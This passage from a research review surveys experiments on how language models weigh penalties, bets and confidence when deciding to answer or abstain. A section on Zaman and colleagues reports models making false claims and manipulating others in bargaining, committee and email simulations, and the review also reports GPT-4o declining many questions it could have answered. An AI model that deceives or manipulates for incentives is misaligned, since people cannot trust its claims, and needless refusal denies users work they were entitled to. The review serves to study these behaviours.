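Risk aversion could explain this caution, as Smolin and Wilder note. A model might also have learned from its training text that gambling is unwise, or it might hesitate to recommend a bet on whether a patient is ill. Adding a point to every payoff could help separate these explanations, because it would remove the losses but keep the bet. A loss-averse model should then become less cautious, while a model that dislikes bets should stay cautious.

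Some models may not understand betting language well. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models for fair betting odds on their own answers. Given a short version of the question, GPT-4o offered odds of 1 to 1 on 81% of its answers, which implies that it was 50% sure of them. When asked to reconsider those answers, it kept 96% of them, so the odds, read literally, badly understated how firmly it held to them.

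GPT-5.6 Terra's results are more encouraging than those of most penalty sweeps in question-answering experiments, but they come from an easier test. The decision was the model's whole task, as in Wu and colleagues' box game, where older models also responded sensibly to stakes. All the thresholds were at or below 33%, so the model never had to be nearly certain before acting. The decisions also concerned facts about the world, such as whether a patient was ill, so a model could follow every threshold perfectly and still be unable to predict which coding tasks it would fail.

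Chance can also produce differences in these comparisons. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times and state a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A difference between a model's answers under two wordings may therefore come from the reasoning it happened to write each time, so researchers need many cases or repeated runs.

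### What the bets in the LLMCoin game measured

Todasco also ran his betting game without wagers, a comparison that the contract experiment lacks. Three models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) made predictions about six others on 100 questions. Each predictor played three times with wagers and three times without, giving 5,400 predictions in each condition.

The predictors were right 81.5% of the time with wagers and 79.1% without. A gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time if wagers had no effect (p = .089), so this is weak evidence that betting helps. The questions came in four rounds, and after each one the predictors learned which answers had been correct.

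| Round | Predictions right without wagers | Predictions right with wagers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% |
| 2 | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% |

The first round is the cleanest test of the wording because the predictors had not yet received any results, and the betting runs did worse in it than the runs without wagers. By the fourth round, the betting runs had improved by 12.0 percentage points and the others by 2.9, a statistically significant difference (p = .011). Todasco suggests that a falling balance is a "louder" signal than a plain report of an error.

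Much of that improvement could have come from predicting that strong models would always succeed and weak ones would always fail. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. A predictor that followed this rule would have been right 86.2% of the time, more than the average in either condition. Some betting runs came close to this, and in one of them Mistral predicted that both weak models would fail all 100 questions. Betting may have led the predictors to adopt this rule sooner, without making them better at judging individual questions.

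The two conditions also differed in more than the wagers. Without wagers, the prompt described the predictor as "a careful forecaster" and asked for as many correct predictions as possible. With wagers, it described "an expert gambler" who wanted to earn a lot of LLMCoin. So the experiment can't separate the effects of the role, the goal, the stakes and the running balance.

Bet size was more informative than overall accuracy. The share of correct predictions rose from 73.9% for the smallest stakes, through 76.0% and 89.1%, to 98.8% for the largest. Part of this pattern arises because predictors could bet more in later rounds, when they were also more accurate. The bets in a round could not add up to more than the predictor's balance, so the 150 bets in the first round averaged at most 6,667 coins. By the fourth round the average balance had grown to 4.3 million coins, which allowed bets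 averaging nearly 29,000. The difference between rounds can't explain the accuracy of the largest bets, which were right far more often than the average prediction in any round.

A small stake is also hard to interpret. In one run, Qwen staked a single coin, the closest option to declining, on every prediction in the first round. It may have been waiting for results before risking more, which would be sensible even if it rated most of its predictions as likely to be right. Todasco did not ask the predictors for a percentage confidence in either condition, so his results don't show whether stakes reveal more than a direct question would.

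### Ability, willingness and reported confidence

Talk of stakes could change how many questions a model can solve, which questions it is willing to answer, and how confident it says it is. A single score may not show which of these has changed. The table below shows an invented model that is given 100 questions and loses a point for each error. Each row after the first changes one of these three things.

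| What the wording changes | Answered | Right | Wrong | Average stated confidence | Score at λ = 1 | Right if it had to answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 | 40 | 85% | +20 | 60 |
| Ability | 100 | 66 | 34 | 85% | +32 | 66 |
| Willingness to answer | 80 | 56 | 24 | 85% | +32 | 60 |
| Reported confidence | 100 | 60 | 40 | 70% | +20 | 60 |

The score rises by 12 points whether the model solves six more questions or declines 20 that it would mostly have got wrong. A separate run in which the model must answer every question distinguishes the two cases. In the last row, the model states lower confidence and its overconfidence falls from 25 points to 10, but its answers don't change.

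An experiment that doesn't offer models the option to decline can detect only changes in ability and reported confidence. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid, solving small sudokus and copying distorted text. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts.

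| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No mention of pay | 68.5% |
| No pay for performance | 68.1% |
| $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", no pay | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |

With 3,680 attempts per prompt, the largest difference amounts to about 18 answers. The average could hide gains in some models and losses in others, so Belotti and colleagues also compared results for every pair of model and task. Most pairs changed by no more than two answers out of 20, in no consistent direction. The models already averaged at least 90% on four of the tasks, which left little room for improvement, but promised money also did not help on sudoku, counting zeros or copying strings of symbols, where accuracy was only 25% to 37%.

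A promise of 50 cents did not make these models more accurate. A model can still put more or less computation into a query, because it can write a longer or shorter response and each extra word takes more computation. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that wording can change response length a great deal. GPT-4o's responses averaged 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) with no added message, 598 with a message about losing money, and 305 with one that called the task meaningless. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they explain the result on pay by arguing that each query sets off a fixed computation, so a model has no effort to hold back. The result itself does not depend on that explanation.

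### A promise of $1,000

The same study measured willingness separately from performance, using five older models. In one experiment, a model had to choose one of two tasks to carry out. The researchers promised $1,000 for successfully completing one of the tasks, which they picked at random. In another, the models carried out single tasks with and without the promise, and GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 7.

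| Model | Chose the task with the $1,000 reward | Average grade without the promise | Average grade with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 5.77 | 5.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 5.65 | 5.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 5.28 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 5.11 | 5.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 5.46 | 5.37 |

The models chose the randomly picked task 50% of the time without the promise of money and 81% of the time, on average, with it. But all five did slightly worse work when they had been promised money.

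Choosing the paid task doesn't require self-knowledge, because if one task pays $1,000 and the other pays nothing, the paid one is worth choosing at any chance of success above zero. A refusal would be more revealing, but the experiment had no option to turn down both tasks.

Nahum and colleagues also tried a discouraging message, which said that the task was "likely too difficult for you" and that there was no point in trying hard. The models then chose the task only 12.5% of the time, and Llama chose it less than 1% of the time. The researchers attached the message at random, so it contained no information about difficulty. It is reasonable for a model to trust the message, but its choice then reflects the prompt and not its own ability. The warning in the contract experiment that some tasks are very challenging could have a similar but milder effect.

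### Verbal and binding incentives

A promise of pay may do little because nothing else in the task depends on it. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) distinguish verbal incentives, which only tell a model it will be judged on some result, from binding ones, which change the payoffs within the task. They studied how readily six models misled others or worked against their interests in six simulated settings. They varied the incentive and, separately, whether the prompt forbade or permitted such behaviour.

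Their clearest binding incentive was in a bargaining game, where two players divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them. If the true values are 1 and 100 and the high-value player is honest, the other player gets about 1 token by telling the truth and 50 by claiming 100. In the versions with a penalty, the expected penalty for a false claim is 80 or 250 tokens. The larger one exceeds anything a lie could win, since there are only 100 tokens to divide.

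At that penalty, the five models that reason before replying almost stopped making false claims. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that doesn't, hardly changed. In the table, a larger number means the setting's measure of manipulation changed more as the incentive or the instructions changed.

| Setting | What the stronger incentive added | Effect of incentive | Effect of forbidding or permitting manipulation |
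|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | A larger penalty for false claims | 0.250 | 0.112 |
| Committee | Performance depends on a favoured candidate winning | 0.181 | 0.327 |
| Sorting email | Performance depends on keeping a user's attention on core work | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| Sharing a common fund | Performance depends on the model's own final balance | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Debate | Performance depends on changing jurors' beliefs | 0.014 | 0.007 |
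| Sales | More points for each sale | 0.010 | 0.026 |

Zaman and colleagues classify the bargaining and committee incentives as binding and the other four as verbal, and conclude that verbal incentives appear inert. The evidence for this is weaker than the results for the two groups suggest. The committee incentive was only a statement about how the model's performance would be measured, and an appendix to the study lists it as verbal. If it is verbal, then one verbal incentive had a strong effect, and bargaining is the only binding one left. Zaman and colleagues' conclusion also relies on comparing effect sizes between settings, though they warn that these are not directly comparable.

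The effects also varied between models. In the email setting, the average was 0.079, but the effect was about 0.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 and below 0.05 for the other four models. Comparisons within a setting are safer than comparisons across settings. In the common-fund game, for example, changing what the prompt allowed had about three times as much effect as changing the incentive. Instructions also had a larger effect than numerical stakes in several of the question-answering experiments.

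The penalties in those question-answering experiments were also numbers in a scoring rule, but unlike in bargaining, their size mostly had little effect on what models did. One likely reason is that the bargaining decision is much easier. The model has its true value, so it can tell for certain whether a claim is false, and it only has to recognise that 250 is more than 100. To respond well to a penalty for wrong answers, it also has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. None of the six settings measured whether models would decline a task, so they can show only that some models take a penalty into account when its consequences are clear.

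### Praise for caution

By contrast, a small experiment suggests that wording alone can change behaviour. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave arithmetic and calendar problems to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In one prompt they praised caution and rewarded hedging when the model was uncertain, and in the other they praised competence and rewarded confident, concise answers. They ran each prompt 24 times at each of two reasoning levels.

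| Level of reasoning | Praise for | Correct | Responses with hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high | Caution | 15 and 19 of 24 | 3 to 4 of 24 at each level |
| Medium and high | Competence | 15 and 16 of 24 | 1 of 24 at each level |

Across both levels, the model hedged in 7 of 48 runs when the prompt praised caution and in 2 of 48 when it praised competence. A gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six. The difference in correct answers at the high level, 19 against 16, could also easily be due to chance.

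The hedging was probably in the model's reasoning rather than its final answers. A program counted a response as hedged if it contained a word such as "might", "unsure" or "probably". But under the prompt that offered praise for caution, every final answer passed a check that it was a bare number, so a person who saw only those answers would have noticed no extra caution. The reasoning was about 550 characters longer under that prompt, which left more room for hedging words.

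Ahmed and colleagues report fewer confident errors with praise for caution, four compared with eight. They define a confident error as a wrong answer with no refusal and no hedging word, so the count can fall when the model says "might" more often, even if it gets as many answers wrong. The experiment offers some evidence that praise changes how a model words its answers, but little that it changes what the model can solve or which questions it will answer.

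### Confidence depends on whose answer it is

Wording can also change reported confidence without any mention of rewards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. When the conversation presented each option as the model's own answer, the total was between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. It fell to between 135% and 243% when the conversation presented the same options as the user's answers.

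The options were equally likely to be right in both cases, so the change in confidence cannot reflect a change in accuracy. The change could still affect decisions. Suppose a model rates an answer at 80% when the prompt presents it as the model's own and at 65% when the prompt attributes it to the user. At a penalty of 3, where the break-even confidence is 75%, a program that submits answers based on these ratings would submit the answer in the first case and withhold it in the second.

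## Experiments on confidence: does a model's own certainty drive its decision to decline?

The wording of a prompt can change a model's stated confidence without changing its abilities, so a correlation between stated confidence and refusals is weak evidence that one causes the other. Researchers have therefore measured confidence separately from the decision to decline, altered it inside a model, and designed games that don't require the model to report its confidence.

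Two rival explanations apply to all of these experiments. A model may decline because the prompt calls for caution (the compliance objection), or because it detects that a question looks hard for anyone, without using any particular information about its own abilities (general difficulty).

A model that declines questions because they are hard for models in general can look very much like one that knows its own abilities. Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Both would solve 40 and both would fail another 40. Of the remaining 20, each would solve ten that the other would fail. Now suppose the first model answers exactly the questions that the second could solve. It answers 50 questions and gets 40 right, and it would have failed 40 of the 50 it declines. That is the same record as model C, the selective model in the theoretical example, but the first model has used no information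 about itself. This shows only in the 20 questions on which the models differ, where it answers all ten that it would fail and declines all ten that it would solve.

A model that decides whether to decline based on a task's general difficulty, rather than its own certainty, will misjudge the tasks on which its abilities are unusual, though a user who wants fewer wrong answers may not care about the distinction.

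### Confidence measured before the model can abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The researchers also tried a Llama model but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the results describe only models that abstained more often.

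In the first phase, the models had to answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol, and the researchers used the probability of the option the model chose as its confidence. These raw probabilities were far too high, so the researchers rescaled them using another 1,000 questions. Rescaling changes the probabilities but not their order.

Gemma answered 55.1% of the questions correctly. The researchers sorted its answers by confidence into 14 bins, each five percentage points wide. Across the bins, the correlation between confidence and error rate was −0.966, where −1 would mean that the error rate fell in a straight line as confidence rose.

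This correlation is across 14 group averages, and each group can contain both right and wrong answers. On individual questions, Gemma's AUROC was only 0.63. (The study also reports an AUROC of 0.81, apparently for the questions used in rescaling.) Gemma's confidence therefore predicted its error rate well over many questions, but was a poor guide to whether any single answer was right.

### Free abstention and the 38.6% threshold

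In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. The prompt told them to be very careful and that "it's better to be safe than sorry." It also warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstained when free to | Accuracy on the questions it answered | Confidence at which it abstained half the time |
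|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% |

The last column comes from a curve that the researchers fitted to each model's decisions. For Gemma, it was

log-odds of abstaining = 2.69 − 5.57 × confidence − 0.84 × easiness,

where easiness is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. At the average easiness of 0.66, the right-hand side is zero when confidence is about 38%, which makes Gemma equally likely to answer or abstain. (The study gives both 38.4% and 38.6%.) The curve is gradual. It gives a 62% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 30% and a 23% chance at 60%.

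This threshold summarizes Gemma's behavior. The prompt stated no such threshold, and the researchers did not find a rule of this kind inside the model. A risk-neutral score-maximizer would have the same threshold if it lost about 0.63 points per error.

GPT-4o's refusals were only weakly selective. It declined more than half of the questions, yet its accuracy on those it answered rose by only five percentage points. Judging by its score when it had to answer, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. With 300 right answers and 134 wrong ones, it would have scored higher than if it had answered everything or declined everything only under a penalty of between about 1.5 and 2.2 points per wrong answer, with one point per right answer and none for declining.

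The researchers tested whether something other than confidence could explain which questions a model declined. They compared confidence with the easiness score, with how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and with measures of the question's meaning and structure. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these.

The easiness score came from GPT-4o's runs, so for the other three models it is a rough measure of general difficulty. Their own confidence still helped predict their refusals after the researchers accounted for this score. But at equal confidence, Gemma was more likely to decline questions that GPT-4o solved less often. Going from a question that GPT-4o always solved to one it never solved had the same effect as lowering Gemma's confidence by 15 percentage points. General difficulty therefore explains some of Gemma's refusals, and it may explain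 more than the analysis shows because one other model's results measure it imperfectly.

As with the advice in the contract experiment, the call for caution may explain how many questions the models declined, but not which ones.

### Changing confidence inside the model

Even with these controls, a correlation does not show whether low confidence causes refusals. An obscure topic might lower a model's confidence and separately trigger a tendency to decline obscure questions, so that confidence would predict refusals without influencing them. To test for causation, the researchers had to change the model's internal state while keeping the question and prompt the same.

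They did this with Gemma, whose internal workings are open to inspection. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which the preference was slight. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups did not differ in accuracy. The researchers averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector, a direction in the activations that separates the two groups.

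They then added this vector to Gemma's activations on 500 other questions to push it towards high confidence, or subtracted it to push towards low confidence. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of these questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

The question and the call for caution were the same in these runs, so neither can explain the difference. Unlike even a strong correlation, the experiment also rules out the possibility that the internal state merely accompanies refusals, as it would if an obscure topic separately caused both.

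It is less certain that this state is confidence. The researchers built the vector from Gemma's preference for answering over abstaining, so adding it might directly make the model more willing to answer, however confident it is in the answer. They argue against this with a statistical analysis that attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the decision rule. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained whenever the abstention option had more probability than any answer. Shifting probability away from that option is therefore nearly the same as reducing abstention, which makes the 67% figure weak support for a separate step in which confidence changes first and the decision follows.

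The vector might also partly encode how hard a question looks in general, because the researchers balanced the two groups of 25 for the position of the chosen answer but not for difficulty. If so, steering would show that a sense of difficulty drives refusals, but not that this sense is specific to Gemma. The researchers got similar results when they repeated their statistical analysis with difficulty included, but this does not show what the vector encodes.

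Steering changed how often Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. When steered most strongly towards low confidence, Gemma answered a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered most strongly towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right.

Models that reason before acting may be harder to steer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents moving through simple grid worlds described in text. Editing the activations during an agent's reasoning gave only limited control over its next action. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the reasoning from a different decision and forced the agent to act, the action tended to follow the inserted text.

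### Abstaining below an instructed threshold

In the last phase of the DeepMind study, researchers instructed each model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, and to answer only if that estimate was above a given threshold. Otherwise, it was to choose a fifth option, asking an all-knowing adviser. The researchers tested thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

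All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase helped predict which questions they declined. But they did not simply compare the two numbers. For GPT-4o, the instructed threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a threshold equal to its confidence. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when the threshold was only 46%.

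Gemma's results depended heavily on the prompt. With the wording used for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect overall. The researchers then generated 20 rewordings and used one under which Gemma abstained on every question at a threshold of 100%. Because they chose the wording for this behavior, they could not use it to show that Gemma responds to thresholds in general.

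Even with the new wording, knowing Gemma's confidence did little to improve predictions of when it would abstain. On a scale from 0 (no better than using the overall abstention rate) to 1 (predicting every decision perfectly), the threshold alone scored 0.34, and adding confidence raised this to 0.37. For GPT-4o, adding confidence raised the score from 0.11 to 0.24. Compliance therefore explains most of Gemma's behaviour in this phase well, but explains GPT-4o's less well.

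These results are compatible with the poor abstention decisions that Wang and colleagues found in RiskEval, because a model can decline more often when it is less sure and still use a confidence threshold that has little to do with the stakes.

### What stated confidence predicts

The DeepMind researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence in words. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the rescaled probabilities did, with AUROC scores of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. But they improved predictions of which questions a model would decline, even when those predictions already used the probabilities. The models' decisions seemed to depend partly on something that had little to do with whether their answers were right.

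In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested eight models, four of which reason before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told that it could abstain later. It then saw its own answer again and decided whether to give it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". On average, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. Probabilities taken from the models' outputs predicted both about equally well.

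Part of this gap would appear even in a perfectly honest model. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%, its confidence predicts every decision perfectly, but it predicts correctness perfectly only if the model is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. To allow for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the output probabilities could account for in the four models that do not reason. What remained still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. Stated confidence seems to include a readiness to stand by an answer that is separate from the evidence for it.

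To test the two rival explanations more directly, Kumaran repeated the experiment on the same four models with a prompt that left out the call for caution. The models abstained less often, which suggests they had partly been complying with that instruction, but they still abstained more on wrong answers than on right ones. The link between stated confidence and abstention also remained after he controlled for the difficulty of each question.

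Kumaran's steering experiment on Gemma 4 31B avoids the main weakness of the earlier one. He derived a vector related to stated confidence from activations recorded before the model had seen any option to abstain, and adding it still shifted the model's later decisions about whether to abstain. The vector is therefore less likely to represent a simple preference for the abstention option, though it may still reflect a readiness to commit to an answer more than a judgement of accuracy.

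### A game that never asks about confidence

Researchers cannot ask animals how sure they are, so they let the animals opt out of difficult trials. Ackerman (2025) adapted this idea for language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate, and its goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. The conversation begins with a made-up record of earlier questions, from which the model can work out how good the teammate is.

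The teammate's accuracy serves as the break-even confidence. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should answer when its own chance of being right is above 60% and delegate otherwise. The model doesn't have to report its confidence in this game.

Ackerman first tested which questions each model could answer, then checked whether these were the ones it kept for itself. He used science questions from GPQA and factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. To see whether the models were only reacting to surface signs of difficulty, he controlled for several features of the questions:

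- the subject and the difficulty rating given by people, for the science questions;
- the topic and the type of answer required, for the factual questions;
- the length of the question and its share of characters that are not letters.

For some models, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer, a direct measure of how hard the question looked for people in general.

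After these controls, many models were still more likely to keep questions they could answer than ones they couldn't, but the effect was small. The largest correlation across the 17 models and four question sets was 0.3. If a model could solve half of the questions and kept half overall, a simple correlation of this size would mean it kept 65% of the solvable ones and 35% of the others. Newer models generally did better, though few showed the effect on all four sets.

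Correctness is a rough stand-in for confidence, since a model can give high probability to a wrong answer. When Ackerman instead measured how evenly a model spread its probability across the options, the correlation with its decisions reached almost 0.5. This suggests that some models had a usable signal of uncertainty that was only loosely related to whether their answers were right.

The surface cues often predicted the decisions as well as or better than this signal, and the models frequently misread them. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Some models, especially OpenAI's, were also reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record.

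Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the team better than its stronger member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. It also learned to choose its contracts well in the coding experiment. In most other cases the team did substantially worse than its stronger member, so the model would have done better by always answering or always delegating.

The design largely rules out compliance as an explanation for the correlations. The goal was to score well, and a general willingness to delegate would apply equally to questions the model could and could not answer. The design also rules out the simpler explanations based on general difficulty, in which a model delegates long questions or those that people find hard. But Ackerman did not control for how other models did on the same questions. Some questions may be hard for most language models for reasons that human ratings and question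 length don't capture, and a model that recognized them would still have passed his test.

### Can a model anticipate its own answer?

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tested whether a model can predict its own answer to a question, which is different from judging whether it could answer. He showed a model a question it had answered before, hid its answer, told it the answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one. A model that can predict its original answer should avoid giving it again.

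Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, in which the model was told only that its response had been lost and that it should choose again. Suppose a model changes 10% of its answers in the neutral version and 40% in the game. The increase is 30 percentage points out of a possible 90, so the model scores one third. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

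A model could also raise its score by guessing at random, picking an implausible option, or choosing more erratically. Ackerman checked for these strategies in the models whose probabilities are available. Among these, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that matched none of the strategies on both multiple-choice sets. When these three models changed an answer, they tended to switch to the option they had originally ranked second.

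A call for caution cannot explain this. General difficulty in its usual form can't either, because knowing that a question is hard doesn't tell a model which option it chose. But a model told that its earlier answer was wrong may avoid the most tempting option and take the next most plausible one, as it would if someone else had given the wrong answer. Telling models that another test-taker's hidden answer was wrong would help to distinguish this from a model anticipating its own answers, since a model that does so should behave differently when the mistake was not its own.

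### When actions contradict stated confidence

If confidence drives decisions, a model's actions should match the confidence it reports. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found many mismatches. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three settings. In each setting, they measured the model's confidence in one conversation or prompt and observed its actions in another.

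The first setting was a prediction market, with 366 questions about future events. A model that thinks an event has a 60% chance should bet on it when the market price implies 45%, and against it when the price implies 75%. Most of the models did this when the event was a fair coin toss. On the real questions, each model bet on the side that matched its measured confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time.

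The bets were not random, since a model told to maximize its expected winnings usually chose the same side as when told to use a more cautious rule, with a correlation of around 90%. The betting prompt asked the model to estimate the probability afresh, with the market price in view, so the model may have formed a different belief from the one measured earlier. Pal and colleagues' example prompt for these questions also shows only a bet on "Yes", which could have influenced the choice of side.

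In the second setting, the model could answer a trivia question or use a search tool that was guaranteed to find the right answer, and it was told to search only if unsure. This is the closest of the three settings to abstention. Pal and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and scored how steadily the share answered without a search rose with confidence, on a scale from −1 to +1. Most models scored above zero but well short of 1, and some scored close to zero, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

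The third setting tested whether models stood by their confident answers when a user told them they were wrong. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on the same scale and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. On the science questions of GPQA, Gemini scored −0.17, so it was slightly more likely to abandon answers it was more confident in.

Some of the mismatch comes from how confidence is measured. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when Pal and colleagues took its confidence from output probabilities, and +0.64 when they used the share of 100 repeated answers that agreed with the original. The model's behaviour was the same, so at least one of these measures poorly reflected whatever influenced that behaviour. Better calibrated models were only slightly more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.17, though seven models are too few to establish much.

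Pal and colleagues accept that their measures may miss the confidence a model acts on, or that the model may have no stable confidence to measure. In the third setting, when the researchers measured confidence by repeated answers, asking the open models to state their confidence as a percentage alongside their answers raised their consistency by 0.19 on average. As in I-CALM, stating a confidence may help a model act on it.

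Most models in the search experiment were not simply complying with the instruction by searching at a fixed rate, because that would score about zero and they scored higher. But Pal and colleagues did not control for general difficulty, so an obscure trivia question could have lowered a model's confidence and prompted a search simply because it looked obscure. Neither explanation accounts for the bets on the wrong side, because the prompt required a bet and neither side was the cautious choice.

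### Decisions that carry more information than reports

Pal and colleagues had to tell the models what to maximize before they could call a bet inconsistent. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed tests that don't require knowing a model's goals or attitude to risk. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to choose an action for the same patient.

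Their first test is whether the action reveals anything about the patient's condition that the stated probability does not. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill and orders further tests for half of them:

| Patients the model rated at 30% | Number | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|
| Model ordered tests | 50 | 22 |
| Model did not order tests | 50 | 8 |

The 30% figure is exactly right for the group as a whole. But the patients who got tests were almost three times as likely to be ill, so the model must have used information it left out of its estimate. If the estimate had included all the relevant information the model had, the two rows would show about the same number of ill patients.

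A model that stated random probabilities and took random actions would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues added a second test. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more worthwhile when the patient is ill. They proved that a broad class of roughly rational decision-makers must pass both tests if the stated probabilities are their real beliefs. This class includes decision-makers who choose partly at random or lean towards a default action. The first test also allows for loss aversion.

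Across four medical settings, the models' actions contained information that their stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. This agrees with Smolin and Wilder's latent-belief results, in which the best models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well.

A model can fail the first test without withholding anything. It would fail if it rounded its estimates to the nearest ten percent. It would also fail if its judgement varied from one conversation to the next, because its action would then reflect a second judgement of the case.

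An instruction to be cautious cannot explain the extra information, since it would apply equally to sick and healthy patients. General difficulty, in a broader sense, could still explain it, because the relevant information is in the patient's record, where any competent reader could find it. Both tests check whether a model's reports match its decisions, and a model could pass them with beliefs about the patient that any other model would share.

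## Training experiments: what happens when penalties become real rewards

A penalty stated in a prompt can change what a model writes in that conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model answers each question several times, and a program compares each answer with the known solution and assigns it a reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make responses with higher rewards more likely. If the reward includes a penalty for errors, the penalty's effect on the model therefore lasts after training ends.

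Mohamadi and colleagues, whose 11-model prompt study found little response to stated penalties, also compared stated penalties with penalties applied in training. They used one small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, and questions from medical entrance exams (the MedMCQA dataset). Raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 should have made the model abstain more, but its abstention rate fell slightly, from 6.6% to 5.9%. They then trained separate copies of the model with the penalty included in the reward. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on 46% of the questions, and the copy trained with a penalty of 5 abstained on 93%.

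### A separate model for each penalty

Reinforced Hesitation, a method from Mohamadi and colleagues, uses the scores +1, 0 and −λ as training rewards, so setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training.

They trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The copies had the same starting point and differed only in λ. Each then attempted 2,538 other problems 16 times. (The researchers also used these problems to decide which stage of training to report, which may flatter the results slightly.)

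| λ in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Conditional accuracy | Share of its declined problems that the λ = 0 model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% | 34% |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% | 41% |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% | 55% |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% | 75% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed about five errors per 100 problems and lost less than one correct answer. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed only 2.5 errors and lost 19 correct answers. When each error deducts 10 points, that still improves the score, but only slightly.

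The last column shows whether the models declined the right problems. It gives the success rate of the λ = 0 model, which almost always answers, on the problems each model declined in at least half of its attempts. The λ = 0 model solved 88% of all the problems but only 34% of those the λ = 1 model declined. In every row, its success rate on the declined problems is below the break-even confidence for that penalty, so declining them was better than submitting its answers.

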